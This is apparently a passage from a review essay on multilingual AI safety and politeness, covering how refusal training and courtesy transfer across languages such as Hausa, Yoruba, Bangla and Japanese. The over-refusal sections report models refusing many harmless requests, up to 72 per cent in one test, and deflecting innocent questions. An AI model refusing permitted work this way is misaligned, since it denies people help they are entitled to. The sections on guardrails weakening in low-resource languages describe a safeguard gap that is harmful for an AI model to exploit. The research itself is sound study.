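Models don't always refuse fewer harmful requests outside English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations in ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese. Of these configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English. That count may overstate how common the pattern is, because the researchers counted one model at four randomness settings as four configurations, and 16 of the 22 were versions of Grok. GPT models, as expected,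 were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the Grok result. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini check Grok's answers for incomprehension, and it found signs of it in only 2.2 per cent. Native speakers checked samples of the safety grades in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, but not in Swahili or Javanese. A simpler explanation is that when a model's safeguards are already weak in English, they can weaken less in another language. Aya 101, which gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of the English requests, also fits this explanation.

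### Training in English and testing elsewhere

Comparisons of finished models can't show whether English safety training transfers to other languages, because companies may also have used safety examples in those languages. To test this, researchers have to control the training, as Li, Yong and Bach (2024) did in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*. They trained models on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless English texts using DPO, the preference-tuning method from the taarof study, and then had the models continue toxic openings in 17 languages.

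Before training, mGPT, a small multilingual model, produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 samples for 46.8 per cent of the openings. Training on English alone cut this share to 3.9 per cent. For Llama 3 8B, the share fell from 64.2 to 20.1 per cent.

Making a continuation less toxic is easier than refusing a request in Yoruba, because a model can do it by choosing milder words, without recognising a harmful purpose or composing a refusal. None of the 17 languages tested was low-resource, because the automatic toxicity scorer didn't support such languages.

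Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) came closer to the Yoruba question in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They trained two sizes of Llama 3.1 to refuse and tested them in 12 European languages. The table gives the share of answers that other models judged harmful. The six less-resourced languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training examples | 8B: better-resourced | 8B: less-resourced | 70B: better-resourced | 70B: less-resourced |
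|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| All 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

English-only training removed most of the harmful answers in every language. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that it is not enough to ensure safety across languages. Their results for the larger model support this, since it still gave harmful answers to 19.8 per cent of requests in Slovenian. However, the 12-language training set was 12 times as large as the English-only set, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of more languages from that of more examples.

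The smaller model's results seem to contradict them, because it gave fewer harmful answers in the less-resourced languages after English-only training than after training in all 12 languages. But after English-only training it also often stopped answering in the user's language, and a refusal in the wrong language still counts as safe. The share of answers in the right language fell by nearly 40 per cent in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

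Another model they tested, gpt-oss-20b, gave harmful answers to at most 2 per cent of requests in each language. It almost always refused with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so a Latvian who doesn't read English would learn only that something had gone wrong.

All these languages have far more digital text than Yoruba. No published study seems to have used only English preference data to train a model to refuse and then had native speakers sort its Yoruba answers into the four outcomes.

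### What languages share inside a model

Li and colleagues also investigated why English training worked in other languages. A model converts the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called internal representations. If sentences with the same meaning produce similar numbers in English and Spanish, a change to how the model handles one language will also affect the other.

In mGPT, 36 of 196,608 units became active before toxic text in many languages and pushed the model towards toxic words in several of them. Training in English made these units less active in all 17 languages. Turning them down without any training cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032 on the scorer's scale, which is good evidence that they help cause toxic text.

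The transfer was weaker where a language's representations matched English less closely. Li and colleagues measured the match by checking how often they could find a sentence's English translation from its representation alone. The correlation between this accuracy and the fall in toxicity was 0.73. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least text in mGPT's training data. It would presumably fall even less in a language with less text than these.

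Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested the idea on Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They took the average representation of harmful English requests and subtracted that of safe ones, which gives a direction, **e**, from safe to harmful. They did the same in each African language to get **t**, and calculated how much of the English direction it retained:

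retained share = (**e** · **t**) / (**e** · **e**) × 100

A score of 100 per cent means that harmful requests in Hausa, for example, shift the model along the English direction as far as English ones do. A score of 0 means no shift along that direction, and a negative score means a shift the opposite way. In Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5 models with seven or eight billion parameters, 11 of the 12 scores for literal translations were below 10 per cent, including six that were negative. The other score was 27 per cent, for Swahili in Llama.

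These numbers describe the models' internal states, not their answers. A low score could mean that the model misses the harm or that it registers the harm differently than in English. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports the second reading. Its analysis still detected harmfulness in models' representations of lower-resource languages, even where the models seldom refused, though the signal was weaker. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar result for a model tested in English and several Indian languages. The model's middle layers detected harm in much the same way in every language, while a separate process in later layers produced the refusal.

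The two readings may hold for different languages. Indian languages such as Hindi have much more text than Twi, so models may link them to English more closely. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that a Qwen2.5 model separated harmful from harmless requests poorly in Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. If a model detects the harm but doesn't act on it, a modest amount of safety training might be enough, but a model that can't tell the requests apart needs to learn more of the language first.

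### Learning to refuse in Hausa

A developer could also train directly in the language. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, in Hausa. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples, and people corrected 3,000 of them. Gemini graded answers to 500 harmful and 200 harmless requests. The quality score, from 0 to 1, measures how good the Hausa was in answers to harmful requests.

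| Version | Harmful requests "refused" | Quality of those answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100% | 0.02 | 10% |
| Fine-tuned on 3,000 corrected examples | 100% | 0.24 | 41% |
| Fine-tuned on all 10,000 | 100% | 0.35 | 25% |
| Fine-tuned on all 10,000, then DPO | 100% | 0.04 | 11% |

The first row is the clearest example of a safety score that means almost nothing. The judge labelled each answer only as safe or unsafe, and every safe answer counted as a refusal. Gemini rated 96 per cent of these supposed refusals as low quality, and in the published examples the model often failed to engage with the Hausa at all.

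Fine-tuning improved the model's Hausa but also made it refuse many harmless requests. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning teaches a model how to refuse and DPO teaches it when to do so. The claim about DPO is doubtful, because after DPO the scores for quality, helpfulness and needless refusals were all close to those from before any training. The model may instead have lost what it learned in fine-tuning, including the tendency to refuse too much.

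No Hausa speakers graded the answers. Gemini's grades of Igbo in CAB-Igbo suggest that it can recognise garbled text, so the very low scores are probably right. It is less clear whether the best version's refusals would satisfy a Hausa speaker.

### Needless refusals

Akinode and colleagues also gave models 100 harmless requests on topics close to the harmful ones. GPT-5.2 refused 72 per cent of them in English and 59 per cent in Yoruba, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 46 per cent in English and 32 per cent in Yoruba. These rates seem too high for harmless requests. GPT-4.1 may have counted cautious answers as refusals, and the native speakers' check would not have caught this because it covered only harmful requests.

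Models refused innocent questions less often in Yoruba than in English, but more often deflected them with irrelevant answers. Claude Opus 4.8 deflected 16 per cent of such questions in English and 39 per cent in Yoruba.

Models rarely refuse ordinary questions needlessly. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused none of the medical questions in English, 1.5 per cent in Swahili and 2 per cent in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06 per cent across nine languages.

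### How a refusal sounds

Declining a request threatens the other person's face, in Brown and Levinson's terms, and people usually soften it with an apology, a reason or an alternative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), an analysis of how models refuse, found that 90 per cent of refusals were explicit. Only 3 per cent opened with an explanation, and no model hedged. Many people who receive a blunt refusal asked for something harmless, though bluntness may be right when a request is dangerous.

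In Yoruba, a refusal also needs the right pronoun. Neither of the two studies that tested Yoruba answers graded respect or asked native speakers whether the refusals sounded polite. A model would get full marks for safety in both studies if it clearly declined an elder's request, even if it addressed the elder with the informal *o*.

The closest evidence comes from Farsi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' refusals in Farsi often began with an explanation, and some offered a legal or ethical alternative without ever stating that they were refusing. The evaluators suggest this may reflect Persian manners, since an outright refusal can seem impolite, but they didn't test this.

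The automatic judge missed refusals in Farsi unless they came at the start of the answer. A model that refused more tactfully, later in the answer, would have received a worse safety score than one that opened with "I cannot". Using such a judge in preference tuning would reward blunt refusals.

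## Courtesy training in English and in the user's language

Developers tune chatbots to word ordinary answers pleasantly, probably with mostly English examples. The chatbots learn to thank, apologize, hedge and give praise before any criticism. Only some of these habits carry over to languages such as Bangla or Javanese, and a model has to learn the rest of each language's politeness from text in that language.

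### How tuned models are polite in English

In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins gave people and models short scenes in which someone asks a speaker for an opinion on, for example, a poem. Each scene gave the speaker's true opinion, on a scale from zero to three hearts. Some scenes also said whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both, while others gave no goal.

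In one task, 156 people and three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote replies in their own words. Another 156 people then chose between a person's reply and a model's. They preferred the model's reply in 66 per cent of trials overall, 72 per cent when the goal was to be informative and 58 per cent when there was no goal.

Zhao and Hawkins also labelled the politeness strategies in the replies, using Brown and Levinson's categories. People and models both gave more compliments as the rating rose, but people hedged less when they liked the work, while models kept hedging. For a poem worth two hearts out of three, a person wrote that it "has merit and it's pretty good". A model's reply praised most of the poem but mentioned "definitely room for improvement in a few places".

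The difference between people and models is statistically significant but small. The researchers measured it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical. It was 0.023, compared with 0.286 between replies to the worst and best performances. The result also depends on careful labelling, because GPT-4.1's first labels differed from the researchers' corrected ones by 0.073, more than people differed from models.

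Raters did not seem to mind the hedging, since the preferred and rejected replies used much the same strategies. Preference tuning trains models on choices like these, so raters who like a reply overall will also reinforce any unnecessary hedges in it.

The free-writing task had no untuned models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the hedging. A multiple-choice version did include some. Models chose among eight replies, from "It was terrible" to "It wasn't amazing", 30 times per scene. The researchers compared the model's choices with people's using rank correlation and the mean squared error:

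MSE = (1/n) Σ (m − h)²

Here m is the share of the model's answers that went to an option, h is the share of people's answers that did, and n is the number of shares compared.

| Model | Rank correlation: untuned / tuned | Mean squared error: untuned / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 / 0.17 | 0.052 / 0.061 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.043 / 0.080 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 / 0.73 | 0.034 / 0.023 |
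| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.028 / 0.033 |

The tuned versions ranked the options slightly more as people did, but three of the four were further from people in how often they chose each option. This may be because models tended to give the same answer every time. If 60 per cent of people say "It wasn't terrible" and a model always says it, the model picks the most common answer but picks it too often.

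Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to be "helpful and harmless" may make them too soft when bluntness is appropriate. Their figures give this little support. In scenes where the goal was to be informative, the Pearson correlation with people's answers rose after tuning, from 0.36 to 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.47 to 0.65 for Qwen2.5 72B. Rank correlation also rose for Llama but fell slightly for Qwen. A correlation doesn't show whether the remaining errors were too soft, but the untuned versions were not clearly better at being blunt.

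### What could carry over from English

Suppose a Bangla-speaking student asks a chatbot to write a message to a teacher who has sent a file that won't open. The table shows a constructed example, not a model's output.

| Meaning | Too familiar | Suitable for a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you very much for your message." | *Tomar message-er jonno onek dhonnobad.* | *Apnar message-er jonno onek dhonnobad.* |
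| "Sorry, could you please send the file again?" | *Dukkhito, tumi ki doya kore file-ta abar pathate parbe?* | *Dukkhito, apni ki doya kore file-ta abar pathate parben?* |

The familiar version has everything that English courtesy training is likely to reward: thanks, an apology, "please" (*doya kore*) and a request phrased as a question. It is still not polite enough, because *tomar*, *tumi* and the verb *parbe* address the teacher as a peer or a younger person, but only those three words need to change.

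English examples can't directly teach a model to choose between formal and informal pronouns. Translating them doesn't solve the problem, because English "you" can be either. In an example from *Using natural language prompts for machine translation* (2022), Google Translate rendered "you" with the informal Spanish pronoun. Adding a prompt to the text made it switch to the formal pronoun and replace the verb *sacaste* ("you got") with the more formal *obtuvo*. That system is old, but newer ones still have to resolve the same ambiguity.

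Preference tuning in English improves the overall quality of answers in other languages. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* (2024) reports that a model tuned only on English preferences won 46.3 per cent of comparisons in languages absent from its tuning data. A win rate below half can still be an improvement, because some comparisons end in ties. Tuning on five languages raised the win rate to 54.9 per cent. But a more accurate or complete answer can win a comparison even if it uses the wrong form of "you".

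In *Pak3H*, Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026) similarly argue that earlier work on transfer measured overall performance and not how well the tuning suited a particular culture. They gave models 4,445 instructions in English and Urdu. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3 70B all had lower win rates in Urdu, and the gap was larger for instructions adapted to Pakistani life than for plain translations. The win rates compare the models' answers with different reference answers in each language, so the references may account for part of the gap. The win rates also don't show how often the Urdu answers used an unsuitable register.

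### The same model before and after tuning

A decisive test of English courtesy tuning would compare the same model before and after the tuning, using the same prompts in the user's language. In Bangla, for example, half the prompts could call for *apni* and half for *tumi* or *tui*. Native speakers would score the pronouns separately from the thanks, apologies and hedges. Because any tuning can make a model better at following instructions, the test would also need a second copy of the model, tuned on the same number of English examples that reward accuracy but not courtesy.

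| Change after English courtesy tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More thanks and hedges, same pronouns | Softening transfers, but honorifics need their own training |
| More thanks and hedges, and *apni* for everyone | The model treats *apni* as one more way to soften |
| Pronouns fit the listener better | English examples taught the model something about relationships |
| No change | Courtesy learned in English stays in English |

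The second result would help to explain the over-politeness that *BanglaSocialBench* found in finished models.

No published study seems to have compared courtesy training in English with courtesy training in the user's language. The nearest is *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which tested control of register in Greek before and after fine-tuning in Greek. Scores out of 46 rose from 40 to 44 for one Nemotron model and from 37 to 43 for another, fell from 45 to 42 for Qwen, and stayed at 39 for gpt-oss. With so few items, changes of three or four could be due to chance, and even the rise of six is borderline. The results suggest that fine-tuning in a language need not harm control of register and may help models that start out weak. They are not evidence about courtesy training in English, because the fine-tuning was in Greek.

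*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made a full comparison of models before and after tuning, but it was in English and tested understanding. The models had to explain why someone might answer "Are you going to the gym?" with "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1, acting as judge, rated the explanation from the preference-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B better than the untuned version's 84 per cent of the time. Some of this gain may come from clearer writing, and a model that explains a joke well may still address someone with the wrong pronoun.

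Yu and colleagues' method is still useful. Untuned models often continue a prompt instead of answering it, so they used a prompt template that helps such models give coherent answers, and used it for the tuned versions too. The template may not be enough in every language. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) included tuned and untuned versions of Llama 3.1 405B in English, but the model produced no usable texts in Czech. For a language with less text than Czech, a tester could give the model ready-made sentences, as the Urdu test of verb agreement did, and compare the probabilities it gives to *parbe* and *parben*.

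### Polite prompts are a different question

In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) studied the politeness of users' prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. They wrote a set of prompts called PLUM, with 500 per language in five styles that ranged from friendly to condescending. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered each prompt after a polite conversation, after a rude one and with no earlier conversation, which produced 22,500 replies.

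Automatic tools scored the replies on coherence, clarity, depth, responsiveness, context retention, toxicity, conciseness and readability. None of these scores measures whether a Hindi reply uses a suitable form of "you", so the study doesn't show whether English courtesy transfers to Hindi.

The paper's conclusions about prompts are also stronger than its results support. It concludes that deferential prompts work best in Hindi, but they were the best style for only two of the five models. In English, plain commands had the highest average score across the five models (0.63), and condescending prompts (0.61) scored slightly above friendly ones (0.60). The Hindi scores were lower than the English ones, but one of the scoring tools checks grammar with a model trained on English sentences, and another uses a readability formula designed for English.

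Other evidence also suggests that a prompt's tone has only a small effect. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) compared the accuracy of GPT, Gemini and Llama models under polite, neutral and rude prompts. The models were less accurate with very rude prompts in 27 of 36 comparisons, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Researchers could still use PLUM's Hindi prompts to study register by varying only the pronoun in each prompt and counting how often the reply uses the same one. Using the same pronoun would sometimes be wrong, since a grandfather who says *tum* to a young assistant may well expect *aap* in return.

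### Japanese email as a control

Japanese has far more digital text than Javanese or Yoruba. If models also make register errors in Japanese, a shortage of text can't be the whole explanation.

In *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation*, Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2026) built a test called JaSocial for this kind of error. An earlier description of the test, *JaSocial* (2025), lists 1,200 human-written emails, 200 for each of six relationships.

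| Direction | At university | At work |
|---|---|---|
| To someone junior | Teacher to student | Employee to subordinate |
| To someone senior | Student to professor | Employee to boss |
| To an equal | Student to friend | Employee to colleague |

Two of the published sentences apologise and make a request, but they differ in register. *Taihen mōshiwake nai no desu ga, go-rikai no hodo yoroshiku onegai shimasu* ("I am terribly sorry, but I ask for your understanding") uses humble and polite forms. *Mōshiwake nai kedo narubeku hayaku onegai!* ("Sorry, but as soon as you can, please!") is informal. A model could learn from English to pair an apology with a request and still send the informal sentence to a professor.

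The 2025 design uses classifiers to judge which relationship a model's email seems to fit, what share of its sentences thank, apologise or make requests, and what share use each type of honorific. It scores the email by how closely these results match what is typical for the situation. An email with the usual number of humble verbs can therefore score well even if it applies one to the wrong person, and an email can lose marks for being acceptable but unusual.

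Liu and colleagues conclude that current models have a limited ability to capture cultural nuance. This is some evidence that scarce training data is not the only cause, but emails to a boss are mostly private, so a model may have read far more Japanese news and fiction than office correspondence.

Their earlier work is weaker evidence. *Evaluating LlaMA-2's Adaptation to Social Context in Japanese Emails via Fine-Tuning* (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on business emails because the original model struggled to adapt its emails to different social situations. Llama 2's training text was mainly English, so it contained little Japanese.

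Korean is rich in text, and its polite and formal endings are common. Yet the in-car assistants that Jeong and colleagues tested often mixed the two, even when the prompt specified the speech level. More text alone may therefore not be enough to make a model keep to one level throughout an answer.

### Training on Bangla letters

Developers can also teach register directly. Shuvo and colleagues built BLADE, a dataset of 4,196 Bangla letters and dialogues from textbooks, websites and their own writing. They rejected about 23 per cent of the texts they found online because of inconsistent register or faulty structure. Most of the letters are formal applications, such as a pupil's request for leave from school.

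They first tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, without any training. Three native-speaking experts rated samples from 1 to 5. The paper gives one set of scores, apparently for the five models together.

| Prompt | Structure | Fluency | Cultural alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.85 | 2.40 | 2.15 |
| With explicit format instructions | 4.20 | 3.80 | 3.50 |

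Cultural alignment, which here means consistent use of honorifics, rose by 1.35 points without any training, so the models could evidently use honorifics more consistently in Bangla than they did by default. The cause of the rise is unclear, because the paper reports using its structured template for the basic prompt too, and that template already tells the model to keep honorifics consistent.

The researchers then fine-tuned four small models on 3,356 of the examples. These scores average structure, fluency and cultural alignment.

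| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 2.13 | 4.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.21 | 4.70 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 2.05 | 4.63 |
| TigerLLM 1B | 1.80 | 4.61 |

The improvement is much too large to dismiss, although each score may be based on only about a dozen texts. The experts rated 100 samples, which would be split eight ways if they covered all four models before and after training.

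Shuvo and colleagues conclude that culturally specific data matters more than model size. They point out that the fine-tuned Qwen2 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on a measure of similarity in meaning, by 0.748 to 0.728. But only Qwen2 had been trained on the format, and Gemini scored 0.751 when it was given format instructions.

### Register or a learned letter

A published example suggests that the models memorized some of the letters. Given only the prompt "Application for advance leave", the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 dated its letter 18 October 2024 and addressed it to the headmaster of Solmaid High School and College in Dhaka. A sick-leave letter in the dataset has the same date, school and address. The researchers rated the new letter 9.5 out of 10, although it continues after the signature with another, slightly garbled appeal, which breaks the order that the training was meant to teach.

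As with the training on taarof, a model can score well on register by learning a few rules if the test resembles the training. Formal applications always use *apni*, and their set phrases, such as "with due respect", hardly vary. A model that has memorised these phrases will produce correct honorifics without using any information about the reader.

The test set probably resembled the training set closely. BLADE has about two examples per topic, and the researchers describe dividing them by broad category, not by topic, so many of the test topics may also have appeared in training. The DeepSeek model's BLEU score rose from 0.78 to 17.73, but similar wording in the two sets would raise the score even if the model had learned nothing general about respect.

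The dataset also has few examples from which a model could learn when *apni* is wrong. Of its 2,008 topics, 1,221 are applications and only 170 are informal dialogues. The automatic error check covered *tumi* and *tui* in formal texts but not *apni* in informal ones. Shuvo and colleagues acknowledge the bias toward formal texts. They describe Bangla as having two levels, which leaves out *tui*, although their annotation rules mention it.

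The training is still useful. A model that reliably writes leave applications helps someone who needs one, as long as they correct the name of the school. But the results don't show that the model could write to anyone else.

A simple test would have the model tell a headmaster, a classmate and a younger sister the same news, that the writer will be away for three days because of a wedding. The prompt should name a school that isn't in the dataset. Graders should check titles and other terms of address as well as pronouns, because *NormGenesis* (2025) found generated dialogues in low-resource languages that combined a formal pronoun with a casual term of address in one sentence. If the model addresses the sister with the respectful *apni* and asks her to grant three days' leave, it has learned to write a leave application but not to adjust its register to the reader.
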